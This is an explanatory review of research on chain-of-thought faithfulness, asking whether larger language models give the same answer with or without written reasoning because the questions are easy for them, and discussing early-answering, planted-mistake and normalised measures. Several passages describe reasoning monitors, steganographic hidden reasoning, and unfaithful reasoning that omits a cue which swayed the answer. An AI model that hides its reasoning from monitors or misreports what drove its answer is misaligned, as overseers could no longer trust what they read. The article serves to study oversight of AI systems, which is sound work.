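# Do larger models rely less on chain-of-thought because they can answer easy questions without it?

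## What it means for a model to rely on its written reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer a question immediately or first write out some reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) describes this as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. In one of its examples, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the sample solution in the prompt showed only a final answer. When the sample also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write at length before they answer.

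People can read a model's written reasoning, which makes it attractive for oversight. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose using automated monitors to check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. How useful this is depends on how the reasoning relates to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that larger models often gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. They suggested that a capable model can already predict the answer, so the reasoning has little effect on it. This explanation is still disputed, partly because different papers use the same terms to mean different things.

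### How a language model produces an answer

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each list (a step called attention), then applies a calculation to each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

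A transformer uses the same number of layers to produce each token, whether it is "the" or the last digit of a long sum. This limits how many operations the model can carry out in sequence for each token, with each operation using the result of the one before, though it can do many operations in parallel. The model can carry out longer sequences by writing out intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues explain that information inside a transformer moves up the layers and forward along the text, never back down, so a result from a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it out as a token, which then becomes input. They therefore describe the chain of thought as a working memory, and argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it at some point.

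Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a version of this. They classify problems by the Boolean circuits (networks of AND, OR and NOT gates) that can solve them. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers directly can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve, a class known as AC⁰. If a fixed-depth transformer can write T intermediate tokens first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided that the lists of numbers representing its tokens grow slightly with the length of the input. The theorems cover what a transformer could compute with some setting of its internal weights, and they don't show what a trained model actually does with a particular question.

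If a model's training data mentions Paris and France many times, the model can answer "French" straight away when asked which language most people in Paris speak. The largest model in the study by Lanham and colleagues had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the usual measure of size). Given the addition task 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34, it added the numbers in pairs, wrote down 181 + 140 + 79 + 92, and then answered 492.

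A model's direct answer is the reply it gives when it must respond without written reasoning. A deep enough model might correctly add eight numbers this way, because adding them in pairs takes only three rounds, which it might complete internally. How hard the sum is therefore depends on the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, call this model-relative difficulty and gauge it by a model's accuracy on the task. It need not match what people find hard.

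### Two links that are easy to confuse

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the question stays in its context, so the answer can come from either the question or the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes these as two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the chain of thought and the other a shortcut directly from the prompt.

Reliance is how far the final answer depends on the written steps. Researchers test this by deleting the steps, cutting them short, or altering one and letting the model carry on. Suppose a model writes 181 in its working and answers 492. If an experimenter changes the 181 to 191, the answer relied on that step if it becomes 502, but not if it stays at 492.

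Faithfulness is how accurately the written reasoning represents the process that produced the answer. It depends on what happened inside the model, so editing the text cannot establish it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept that a faithful chain of thought may leave out much of the internal computation, provided it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to guide the decision.

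One link runs from the written text to the answer, and the other from the internal computation to the written text. Jia and Mu are careful to limit their claim to the first link. Much of the literature is less careful, according to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. Papers call a model faithful when its answer depends only on the text, but as nostalgebraist argues, this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

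Suppose a model cannot do the long sum directly. It works out 181 as it writes it, then uses that figure in the next line to get 492. The written text is part of the calculation as well as a report of it.

Suppose the same model has to explain itself before it answers the question about Paris. It writes that Paris is in France and that people in France speak French, then answers "French". It would have given the same answer without the explanation, so it does not rely on it, but the explanation may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the company's model Claude had to name the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The researchers could identify an internal step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin, although Claude had written neither down.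 If Claude had written out those steps first, they would have described its reasoning accurately without changing its answer. In nostalgebraist's diagram of such cases, the text and the answer are separate products of the same internal reasoning.

Reliance without faithfulness is perhaps less intuitive. If the prompt for the long sum includes a remark that the total is probably 502, the model might write 191 for the first pair to reach that total, present it as the sum of 95 and 86, and add the rest correctly. If someone then corrects 191 to 181, the model arrives at 492. Its answer depends on the written figures, even though it misreports where one of them came from. A more exotic possibility is steganography, in which the text gives one argument openly while its wording encodes a different, hidden argument that the model acts on.

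Anthropic found that when Claude added 36 and 59, it combined two parallel calculations, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. If a model wrote that description before answering but still got its answer from the parallel calculations, the text would neither produce the answer nor explain how the model got it.

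### Post-hoc reasoning and disclosure

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning written after the model has already settled on an answer. The explanation about Paris and the story about carrying the one are both post hoc, but only the explanation about Paris is faithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful, but they add that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if it is not post hoc. This is why a test of reliance is informative about faithfulness at all. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts written reasoning as computation with written reasoning as rationalisation. The Paris explanation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the model doesn't use it to compute the answer and nothing in it is made up.

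Some definitions count reasoning as unfaithful if the model didn't need it, even when it is accurate. Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be causally relevant, the conclusion must causally depend on them, the text must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning must be sound (a requirement they hold less strictly, because a model can itself reason badly). This definition, like the one in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, makes dependence part of faithfulness, so text that a model could drop without changing its answer is unfaithful. The stricter usage is reasonable, and text that meets it may well be useful for monitoring. But it settles much of the present question by definition, because reasoning will be "unfaithful" on every question that a model can answer without help from its text.

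Disclosure is the narrower question of whether the written reasoning mentions a factor known to have changed the answer, such as the remark about 502. Experimenters usually study it by planting hints of that sort. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, distinguishes disclosing a cue from depending on the written steps. In the example of the remark, the answer depends on the steps even though they don't mention the cue. Researchers disagree about what a missing disclosure proves about faithfulness. Barez and colleagues argue that leaving out a critical cause makes an explanation incomplete and therefore unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They expect some loss when a computation spread across a whole network becomes a single line of prose.

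### The hypothesis as a chain of claims

With these terms in place, the explanation that Lanham and colleagues proposed can be set out in steps:

1. Larger models can answer more questions directly.
2. On a question that a model can answer directly, written reasoning seldom changes the answer.
3. Over a fixed set of questions, then, the answers of larger models depend less on the text.
4. Measured faithfulness therefore falls with size, if the measure of faithfulness is really a measure of reliance.

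A little arithmetic shows how much the argument can explain. Let p be the share of questions that a model can answer directly, e the chance that written reasoning changes its answer on one of those, and h the same chance on the remaining questions. The share of all questions on which the reasoning changes the answer is

R = p × e + (1 − p) × h.

The same-answer rate, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, is 1 − R. In an invented example, removing the chain of thought changes the answer on 5% of easy questions (e) and 60% of hard ones (h). A small model that can answer 40% of the questions directly then has R = 38%, and a large one that can answer 90% directly has R = 10.5%. Reliance is almost three quarters lower in the large model only because more of the questions are easy for it, since e and h are the same for both models.

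If this is right, low reliance on written reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that a large model is concealing something. nostalgebraist illustrates this with a thought experiment. An outside force makes a person say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and the person regains control just before the last word, which names the language spoken in Paris. "French" is the correct answer, but it would count as unfaithful in an experiment that plants mistakes in the reasoning.

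This argument could fail in several ways. A model that can answer a question directly might still let its written steps override that answer, in which case e would not be small. Or h might also fall with size, with larger models coming to disregard their steps on hard questions too. That would be more worrying for anyone who hopes to monitor models by reading their reasoning, and the ease of the questions could not explain it. The formula also assumes that a model can use written steps, which may not be true of very small models.

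Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. The hypothesis is that as models grow, they need written reasoning for fewer questions. If so, size alone should make little difference among questions that are equally hard for the models compared, and reliance on written reasoning should not fall at all on a task that none of them can do without it.

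Opinion divides roughly three ways. Lanham and colleagues suggested the ease of the questions as one possible cause of the fall in measured faithfulness, and nostalgebraist is more willing to treat it as a main cause. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* raises the objection that the measure mostly reflects a model's accuracy, so changes in it with model size reveal little about faithfulness. Others hold that the important failures have causes unrelated to ease, such as biases and hints that sway an answer but never appear in the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues stress such failures, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines misleading reasoning on naturally worded, unmanipulated prompts.

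## The 2023 experiments behind the hypothesis

Lanham and colleagues published their experiments in July 2023. They first tested whether one large model's answers depended on the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The answers depended heavily on it in some tasks and hardly at all in others. The researchers then tested models of other sizes to see whether any relied on written steps where the large one did not. They gave the ease of the questions as a reason size might matter, but the results from the single large model are equally relevant to that idea.

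### One model and eight tasks

The large model had 175 billion parameters. Its developers trained it to predict text, then made it a helpful assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies people prefer. All the models in the study, large and small, predate reasoning models. Later sections give results from newer and far more capable systems.

The researchers picked eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected written reasoning to help. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA consist of school science questions, and those in ARC Challenge are meant to be too hard for a model that only matches words. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from China's civil service examination. MMLU draws on exams in 57 subjects. In HellaSwag the model has to choose how a passage continues, which is very easy for people. TruthfulQA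 contains questions on subjects about which many people hold false beliefs.

In one AQuA question, 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The task is to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. After the words "Let's think step by step", the model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. The researchers collected 100 samples of such reasoning for each question, with enough randomness that the samples differed. After each sample, they asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability the model gave each option. The reasoning averaged four sentences.

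### Stopping the model early

To find out when the model's answer became fixed, Lanham and colleagues cut each reasoning sample off after every sentence, so a four-sentence sample yielded five versions, from empty to complete. They gave the model each version in place of the original, asked for an answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the complete reasoning. They argued that sentences are post hoc if adding them no longer changes the answer.

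They summarised the results in a score called the area over the curve. The curve shows how often the model's answer matches its final answer as it is given more of its reasoning, and the score is the area between this curve and a flat line at 100%. The curve always ends at 100% because the final answer is the one the model gives with all of its reasoning. Suppose the reasoning has four sentences, and the model matches its final answer 40% of the time with none of them, 50% with one, 60% with two, 80% with three and 100% with all four. The gaps are 60, 50, 40, 20 and 0 percentage points, and joining the values with straight lines gives an area of 0.35. A score of 0 would mean that the model gave the same answer however little of its reasoning it was given. The researchers calculated a score for each length of reasoning and averaged them, giving more weight to more common lengths.

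AQuA, a set of algebra problems, scored 0.44. On this task, the written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, and the model seldom reached its final answer before the last two sentences of reasoning. ARC Easy scored 0.02, and the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of answers there and on ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA.

The model's direct accuracy was 28% on AQuA, where guessing among five options would give 20%, and 96% on ARC Easy. The table gives Lanham and colleagues' results for all eight tasks. Both scores in the table are areas over the curve, and the added-mistakes score comes from a test described below.

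| Task | Early-answering score | Added-mistakes score | Direct accuracy (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 | 2.7 |
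| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 | 0.8 |

The early-answering score falls almost consistently as direct accuracy rises, with TruthfulQA the only exception. The hypothesis predicts this pattern if direct accuracy is a fair measure of how easy a task is for the model. However, there are only eight data points, all from one model, and the tasks differ in more than ease. AQuA and LogiQA both require logical reasoning, so their conclusions may follow more visibly from the written steps, which would make it harder for a model to depart from those steps. The researchers considered both this explanation and the model's limited ability to do the two tasks directly. They came to favour limited ability because the results for a given task varied with model size.

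### Planting a mistake

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is deleted, it did not need the reasoning, but it may still have used it when it was there. Similarly, someone who can add two numbers in their head may still copy the total from a sheet of paper. In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist compares this to "self-repair", a familiar problem in research on the inside of models. When researchers alter one component, a later component makes up for it, and the output hardly changes.

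The added-mistakes test partly closes this gap. The researchers had a separate language model rewrite one sentence of a sample to contain an error. They put the altered sentence back, deleted everything after it, and let the original model write the rest and answer. In the question about TVs, the altered sentence said 20% where the original said 24%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model often picks the nearest option in such cases, though here the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly nearer.

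The tasks ranked in the same order as before, except that HellaSwag moved above MMLU. Every task scored higher than it did in the early-answering test. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the model writes the remaining sentences anew, and two attempts at a question can end in different answers even without a planted error.

ARC Easy is the most informative case for the hypothesis. The model could answer nearly all of these questions directly, and a mistake in its reasoning changed its answer only about 7% of the time on average. In the formula R = p × e + (1 − p) × h, e is the chance that written steps change an answer the model could give directly, and this result is evidence that e is small.

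However, a model can give the same answer despite a planted mistake for other reasons, which weakens this evidence. The researchers judged that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to 20% of attempts may have failed. A genuine mistake may also be irrelevant to the answer, or the model may recover from it in later sentences. nostalgebraist's more basic worry is that the test inserts text the model would not have written itself, so it is unclear how far the result applies to unaltered reasoning.

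Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the exact wording of the reasoning carried hidden information. They asked a language model to reword the opening sentences without seeing the question, then had the original model continue from there. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks. Replacing the reasoning with strings of dots did not improve accuracy either. So where written reasoning raises accuracy, the benefit seems to come from its meaning.

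### Reasoning that changes answers without improving them

The table shows only a weak correlation between how much written reasoning improves accuracy on a task and how much the model relies on that reasoning. LogiQA gained only about one point of accuracy from written reasoning, yet it has the second-highest score on both tests. HellaSwag lost almost five points but still scored higher on early answering than four tasks that gained. Lanham and colleagues found the weak correlation surprising and took it as a sign that reasoning may be faithful even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

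Reasoning can change many answers while barely changing accuracy. Suppose a model answers 42 of 100 questions correctly without reasoning. If writing out its reasoning corrects 13 of its wrong answers and makes 12 of its right ones wrong, the model then gets 43 correct, although at least 25 answers have changed.

On both AQuA and LogiQA, direct accuracy was low and answers depended on the written reasoning, but reasoning raised accuracy by a large amount only on AQuA. These results therefore fit a hypothesis about what a model can answer directly better than one about how much reasoning helps. But the LogiQA result could also be explained by near-guessing. A model that is close to guessing may only slightly prefer one option, so almost any text could change its answer. Its answers would then depend on the written reasoning as these tests measure it, although the model had not worked anything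 out.

### Models of different sizes

For the size study, the researchers used a family of assistant models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Running every truncation and planted mistake on all of them would have taken a great deal of computing, so they used the same-answer rate instead. This rate corresponds to the first point on the early-answering curve, where the model sees none of the chain-of-thought sentences.

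They justified the shortcut by noting that it predicts the results of the fuller tests well. For example, it ranks the eight tasks in the same order. This is reasonable evidence that the shortcut works for comparing tasks, but weaker evidence that it works equally well across model sizes. A large model might need its reasoning less often than a small one and still follow it just as closely when it is present.

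On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On most tasks, the rate of giving the same answer with and without reasoning rose steadily between those two sizes. The 13-billion model changed its answer more often than any other model in the family on every task except AQuA and LogiQA, so the one task where the largest model did not change its answer less often must be one of those two. The largest model had the most trouble answering these two tasks directly. If models rely less on reasoning when a task is easier for them, we would expect reliance to decline last on these tasks.

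On those six tasks, models with fewer than 13 billion parameters relied on their reasoning less than the 13-billion model did, even though they could answer fewer questions without it. Under a simple reading of the hypothesis, they should have relied on it more. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the smaller models were not yet capable enough to use a chain of thought, and point out that these models gained little or no accuracy from one. A high same-answer rate can therefore mean either that a model doesn't need its reasoning or that it can't use it.

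The explanation is plausible, but the LogiQA result weakens it. If the largest model's reasoning could change many answers while adding almost nothing to its accuracy, the lack of an accuracy gain in small models is not good evidence that their reasoning had no influence on their answers. The researchers also found that, on four of the eight tasks, reasoning added most to accuracy at the same model size at which it changed the most answers. A small model may also give the same answer with and without reasoning for simpler reasons, such as a tendency to pick the same option whatever the question. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later proposed a normalised version of the measure for this reason.

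### Addition

The eight tasks differ in subject and style as well as difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers gave the models addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each two or three digits long. The models had to write the total themselves instead of choosing from a list. The two smallest models did not reliably reply with a whole number, so the researchers left them out.

The same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and at any given model size it was higher on the easier versions. This is the cleanest result in the paper because every version requires the same skill and only the amount of work changes. Post-hoc reasoning therefore can't be explained by subject alone, since models went from low to high reliance on chain-of-thought on the same kind of question as the sums got longer.

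On sums, the same-answer rate can be identical to direct accuracy. If a model always gets the total right when it writes out its working, its direct answer matches that total exactly when the direct answer is correct. The same-answer rate must then rise with size if larger models are better at mental arithmetic. In the formula, e is 0, h is 1 and R is 1 − p.

The addition results fit the hypothesis, but they do less to rule out a more worrying possibility, that larger models also start to ignore their working on sums they can't do without it. Such a model would sometimes write out correct working and then give the same wrong total it would have given anyway. Its same-answer rate, meaning how often its answer is the same with and without working, would then be higher than its accuracy without working. Comparing the two figures on the same sums would help to detect this, but the paper reports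 only the same-answer rate for addition.

### How to read the results

Lanham and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they had no separate way to see how the model actually reached its answers, so they could not establish whether a given piece of reasoning was faithful or how much weight each test deserved. They also caution that their results may be specific to assistant models. A model trained only to continue text might stick more closely to what it has already written, because its training rewards that.

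Even so, the paper concludes that reasoning often becomes less faithful as models become more capable, and suggests using a smaller model where faithful reasoning is important. Sam Bowman, a co-author, was more cautious on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He thought the results showed less positive evidence of faithfulness in larger models, partly for predictable reasons to do with the measure's design, but he did not think they clearly showed that faithfulness falls with size.

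Bowman accepted that deleting the reasoning makes less difference as models grow, and he called the text of large models "pretty clearly post hoc in at least some sense". But he saw no evidence in this that the text misleads anyone about how the model reasons. The text would be misleading if, for instance, it implied that changing some fact would have changed the model's answer when it would not have. Deleting sentences cannot test for that. He added that larger models are better at these tasks and that each question has only one right answer, so a measure that can detect faithfulness only when a model makes mistakes is bound to work poorly.

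One reader asked whether performance was therefore a confounding variable, with larger models scoring as less faithful only because they get more questions right. Bowman agreed. The reader proposed comparing faithfulness at a given level of performance, but Bowman replied that the measure gets noisier as performance improves, so even that comparison eventually becomes unreliable. He thought anyone interested in the effect of size should use different measures or different tasks. He also suggested repeating the added-mistakes test across all the model sizes, which would have shown whether large models follow their written steps. He could not promise that anyone would do it.

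Another suggestion was to compare models of different sizes at a point in training where they perform equally well. Bowman wondered what would depend on the result, since "scale" in safety discussions usually just means the best performance a developer can achieve. His doubt is fair if the aim is to decide how far to trust the best available model on a fixed set of tasks. The result matters more when the tasks change, because a large model should go back to relying on its reasoning on harder questions only if it relied on it less because the earlier questions were easy.

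The same issue led to a disagreement about the paper's practical advice. A critic in the discussion objected that nearly everyone will use the best model they have, so the option of a smaller one offers little protection, least of all against deception by the most capable systems. Others replied that people also give better models harder work, and that a model may still need its written reasoning on tasks near the limit of its ability. They expected deception to take more reasoning steps than ordinary tasks, which would make it more likely to appear in the text. One of them acknowledged that this depends on whether the pattern from the 2023 experiments, in which a model relies on its reasoning at least as much on harder tasks as on easier ones, holds in general.

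## The objection that the measure only tracks accuracy

A model's answers with and without written reasoning can agree simply because both are usually correct, just as two students who each score 96% on a test will agree on almost every answer. Oliver Bentham, Nathan Stringham and Ana Marasović of the University of Utah investigated this possibility in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024). They repeated Lanham and colleagues' study of model size on models that anyone can download, and found a similar trend in some of them. They also found that a corrected version of the measure closely tracked accuracy, which made them doubt that it measures faithfulness.

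### Correcting for a favourite letter

On a multiple-choice task, the same-answer rate, S, is the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter with and without reasoning. In their slides, Bentham and colleagues use a question about Huhulians and their TVs to show how S can mislead. Option D is 7.2%, the correct answer, in one ordering of the options and 4.67% in another. A model that answers D both times is biased towards that letter and may not be using the percentages at all.

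The position of the correct option can have a very large effect on accuracy. In the TruthfulQA data, the correct option is always A, and a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters scored 100% without reasoning. After the researchers shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

To correct for this, they asked each question directly a second time with the options shuffled, and counted how often the model picked the same letter:

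N = (questions with the same letter before and after shuffling) ÷ (all questions).

The normalised measure is S ÷ N. A small model that always picks A has S = 100%, so on the original measure it appears to ignore its reasoning. But its N is also 100%, which gives a ratio of 1. A model that guesses evenly among four options has a much lower S, 25%, but its N is also 25%, so the ratio is again 1.

A model that always finds the right answer, with or without reasoning, has an S of 100%. After a random shuffle, the right answer keeps its old letter only a quarter of the time, so N is 25% and the ratio is 4. After normalising, this model therefore scores well above the model that always picks A, whose ratio is 1.

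This also links the corrected measure to accuracy. As a model gets better at finding the right option wherever it appears, N falls, and the ratio rises even if S stays the same.

### What the replication found

Bentham and colleagues could not test Anthropic's own models, because the company offered outsiders only one size at a time. They used three other families:

- Llama 2, from Meta, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.
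- FLAN-T5, from Google, with 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, together with the related FLAN-UL2, which has 20 billion.
- Pythia DPO, a set of small research models trained on human preferences, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

The tasks were the same eight multiple-choice sets and the same kind of addition problems as in 2023. The table gives the Llama 2 results, rounded to whole percentages, with the answer options in their original order.

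| Task | Direct accuracy: 7B / 13B / 70B | Same-answer rate: 7B / 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 75 / 84 / 92 | 76 / 83 / 92 |
| ARC Challenge | 58 / 63 / 77 | 67 / 71 / 76 |
| OpenBookQA | 59 / 64 / 75 | 62 / 67 / 74 |
| HellaSwag | 52 / 59 / 72 | 55 / 60 / 69 |
| LogiQA | 36 / 40 / 44 | 52 / 52 / 58 |
| MMLU | 51 / 54 / 55 | 59 / 63 / 57 |
| TruthfulQA | 29 / 24 / 42 | 58 / 45 / 57 |
| AQuA | 22 / 21 / 26 | 46 / 40 / 39 |

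Overall, larger Llama 2 models more often gave the same answer with and without chain-of-thought, before and after normalising, so reliance on it appeared to fall with size. The decline began below 7 billion parameters, whereas in Anthropic's models it began at 13 billion.

On the first four tasks in the table, direct accuracy and the same-answer rate rose together as models got larger. On AQuA, where guessing would score 20%, none of the three models did much better than chance without reasoning, and the same-answer rate did not rise. When the researchers used one order of options with reasoning and another without it, AQuA's same-answer rate was between 23% and 27% at every size. This fits the idea that larger models rely less on reasoning only where they can answer without it, though AQuA has just 254 questions.

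The Pythia DPO models reproduced the V-shape from 2023. The smallest models almost always gave the same answer with and without reasoning. The share of matching answers fell to a low point at about 1 billion parameters, then rose again in larger models. The V was much shallower after normalising, because the smallest models' answers had matched so often mainly because they kept choosing the same letter.

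The remaining V does not support the ease hypothesis. Bentham and colleagues report that only Llama 2 and FLAN-UL2 beat random guessing on every task, and the Pythia models scored close to chance on most of them. The Pythia models' reliance on chain-of-thought is therefore unlikely to have fallen because the questions had become easy for them.

The same-answer rate showed no clear trend across the FLAN-T5 models alone, but it rose when the researchers included FLAN-UL2. The FLAN-T5 figures deserve little weight. On ARC Easy, the published table gives the same three numbers for the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters, which is probably an error.

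Across all the models and tasks, the original measure had almost no linear relationship with accuracy. R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, was only 0.025, but it rose to 0.74 after normalising. The original value is low partly because small models with a favourite letter give the same answer very often but have very poor accuracy. The way N behaves partly explains the increase after normalising. But division by N cannot be the whole reason, because R² was higher still, at 0.86, when the researchers simply used different option orders with and without reasoning.

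Bentham and colleagues also tested whether the model size at which reliance peaks depends on difficulty. If a model stops relying on its reasoning once a task is easy for it, reliance should start to fall at a smaller size for two-digit addition than for three-digit addition. In Llama 2, reliance peaked at 13 billion parameters for both. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because with three model sizes, a peak between two lower values can only fall on the middle one. They acknowledge that a finer range of sizes might have shown a difference.

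### How much agreement accuracy forces

Some simple arithmetic, which comes from neither paper, shows when the objection is strong. Let a be direct accuracy and c accuracy with reasoning. At most, the model is wrong on a share 1 − a of the questions in one condition and on a different share 1 − c in the other. On all the rest it is right both times, and since each question has one right answer, the two answers agree. The same-answer rate is therefore at least

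a + c − 1.

Anthropic's largest model scored 96% on ARC Easy both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers had to match on at least 92% of the questions. This would be true even if the model had worked out every answer from its written steps, so a same-answer rate above 90% on this task is almost no evidence about how the model used its reasoning.

The same-answer rate also has an upper limit of 1 − |a − c|, because reasoning must change at least as large a share of answers as the change in accuracy. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) gives results for a newer 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 90.5% on ARC Challenge both with and without reasoning. Its answers must therefore agree at least 81% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 23.1% to 91.1%, so its answers can agree on only 14% to 32%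 of the problems. We can tell from accuracy alone that this model's answers depend much more on reasoning in GSM8K than in ARC Challenge.

On harder multiple-choice tasks, accuracy leaves far more room. Anthropic's model scored 42% on LogiQA without reasoning and 43% with it, and those figures are compatible with any same-answer rate from 0 to 99%. To get a single expected value we need an assumption about mistakes. Suppose that whether the model is right with reasoning is independent of whether it is right without, and that its wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. With k options, the answers then agree at a rate of

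ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) ÷ (k − 1).

The first term covers questions where both answers are right, and the second covers questions where both are the same wrong answer. For LogiQA, which has four options per question, this gives about 29%.

By comparison, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 44% and 42% on LogiQA. The formula also gives a same-answer rate of about 29% for these scores, but the actual rate was 58%. The model's preference for a particular letter explains little of the gap, because the rate was still 53% when the options were in different orders. So the measure reflects more than accuracy, at least on this task.

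That information is harder to identify. The reasoning may have been post hoc, or the model may have chosen the same tempting wrong option twice, once in a quick judgement and once after a genuine attempt to work through the problem. The same-answer rate would be high in either case.

### A changed answer may be chance

A changed answer also doesn't necessarily show that the reasoning changed it. Suppose a model is unsure, and gives option B 60% of the time and option C 40% of the time. Two direct answers to the same question will then differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If an experimenter asked for reasoning before the second answer, the reasoning would seem to have changed the answer in those cases even if it had no effect.

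Neither the 2023 study nor the replication reports a control that compares a model's direct answers across two attempts. If 40% of answers change after reasoning, but 30% change between two direct attempts, reasoning accounts for only about 10 percentage points of the change.

The control would need some changes to work with the 2023 method. Lanham and colleagues took the model's most probable option as its answer, so repeating a direct question would nearly always produce the same answer. Experimenters could instead replace the reasoning with irrelevant text, or sample repeated direct answers from the model's probabilities.

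Bentham and colleagues came close to running such a control. When they shuffled the options, they recorded how often a model's direct answer kept the same letter and how often it kept the same content. They normalised with the letter figure, but the content figure is closer to what the control requires, and it rose with model size. Larger models therefore keep the same answer more often even without reasoning, which may explain some of the rise in the same-answer rate with size.

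Another study gives an idea of how much answers can vary by chance. In *Preference Is Not Intervention* (2026), which examined how models use retrieved documents, researchers accidentally ran the same 1,000 conditions twice on one model. Random sampling was turned off, yet the answers agreed only 96.0% of the time. Four points of noise would hardly matter on AQuA, but they could account for much of the effect on the science tasks, where reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the Anthropic model's answers.

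Single attempts can be much less stable when random sampling is on. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, collected problems that a model first got wrong and then got right after a hint that it didn't mention. When the researchers tried these problems again with no hint, the model solved 59% of them, so not every change can be credited to the hint.

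The direction of the changes can help show whether reasoning influenced the answers or they changed by chance. If a model answers the same questions twice without reasoning, its answers should change from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares a small OpenAI model's most common answers with and without reasoning on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Changes towards the correct answer were two to five times as frequent as changes away from it, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. An even balance would be weaker evidence for chance, because reasoning can influence answers and still make as many wrong as it makes right.

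### What the correlation leaves open

The ease hypothesis predicts a correlation between accuracy and the same-answer rate, so an R² of 0.74 is consistent with the view that larger models need their reasoning less. The same correlation would appear if the same-answer rate only measured accuracy, so we can't use it to tell which reading is right.

Bentham and colleagues themselves suggest a mechanism very close to the ease hypothesis. They write that more capable models may store the information in the reasoning steps in their parameters, and use it to answer even when they aren't asked to write the steps out. They say this could distort the measure. To test it, they propose finding where a model stores the information for each step, altering those parameters, and checking whether its answers get worse than they do after random alterations. The answers should get worse if the written steps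 match what the model uses internally.

The objection succeeds against treating the measure as a test of faithfulness. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful, and Angdembay and colleagues provide some evidence for their position. Angdembay's team examined a related score, the average change in the final answer's probability when each step is removed. A higher score is supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning. Yet among correct answers, reasoning that human annotators had judged faithful averaged 0.23, while reasoning they had judged post hoc averaged 0.41. The researchers suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover a missing step, so removing the step doesn't change its answer.

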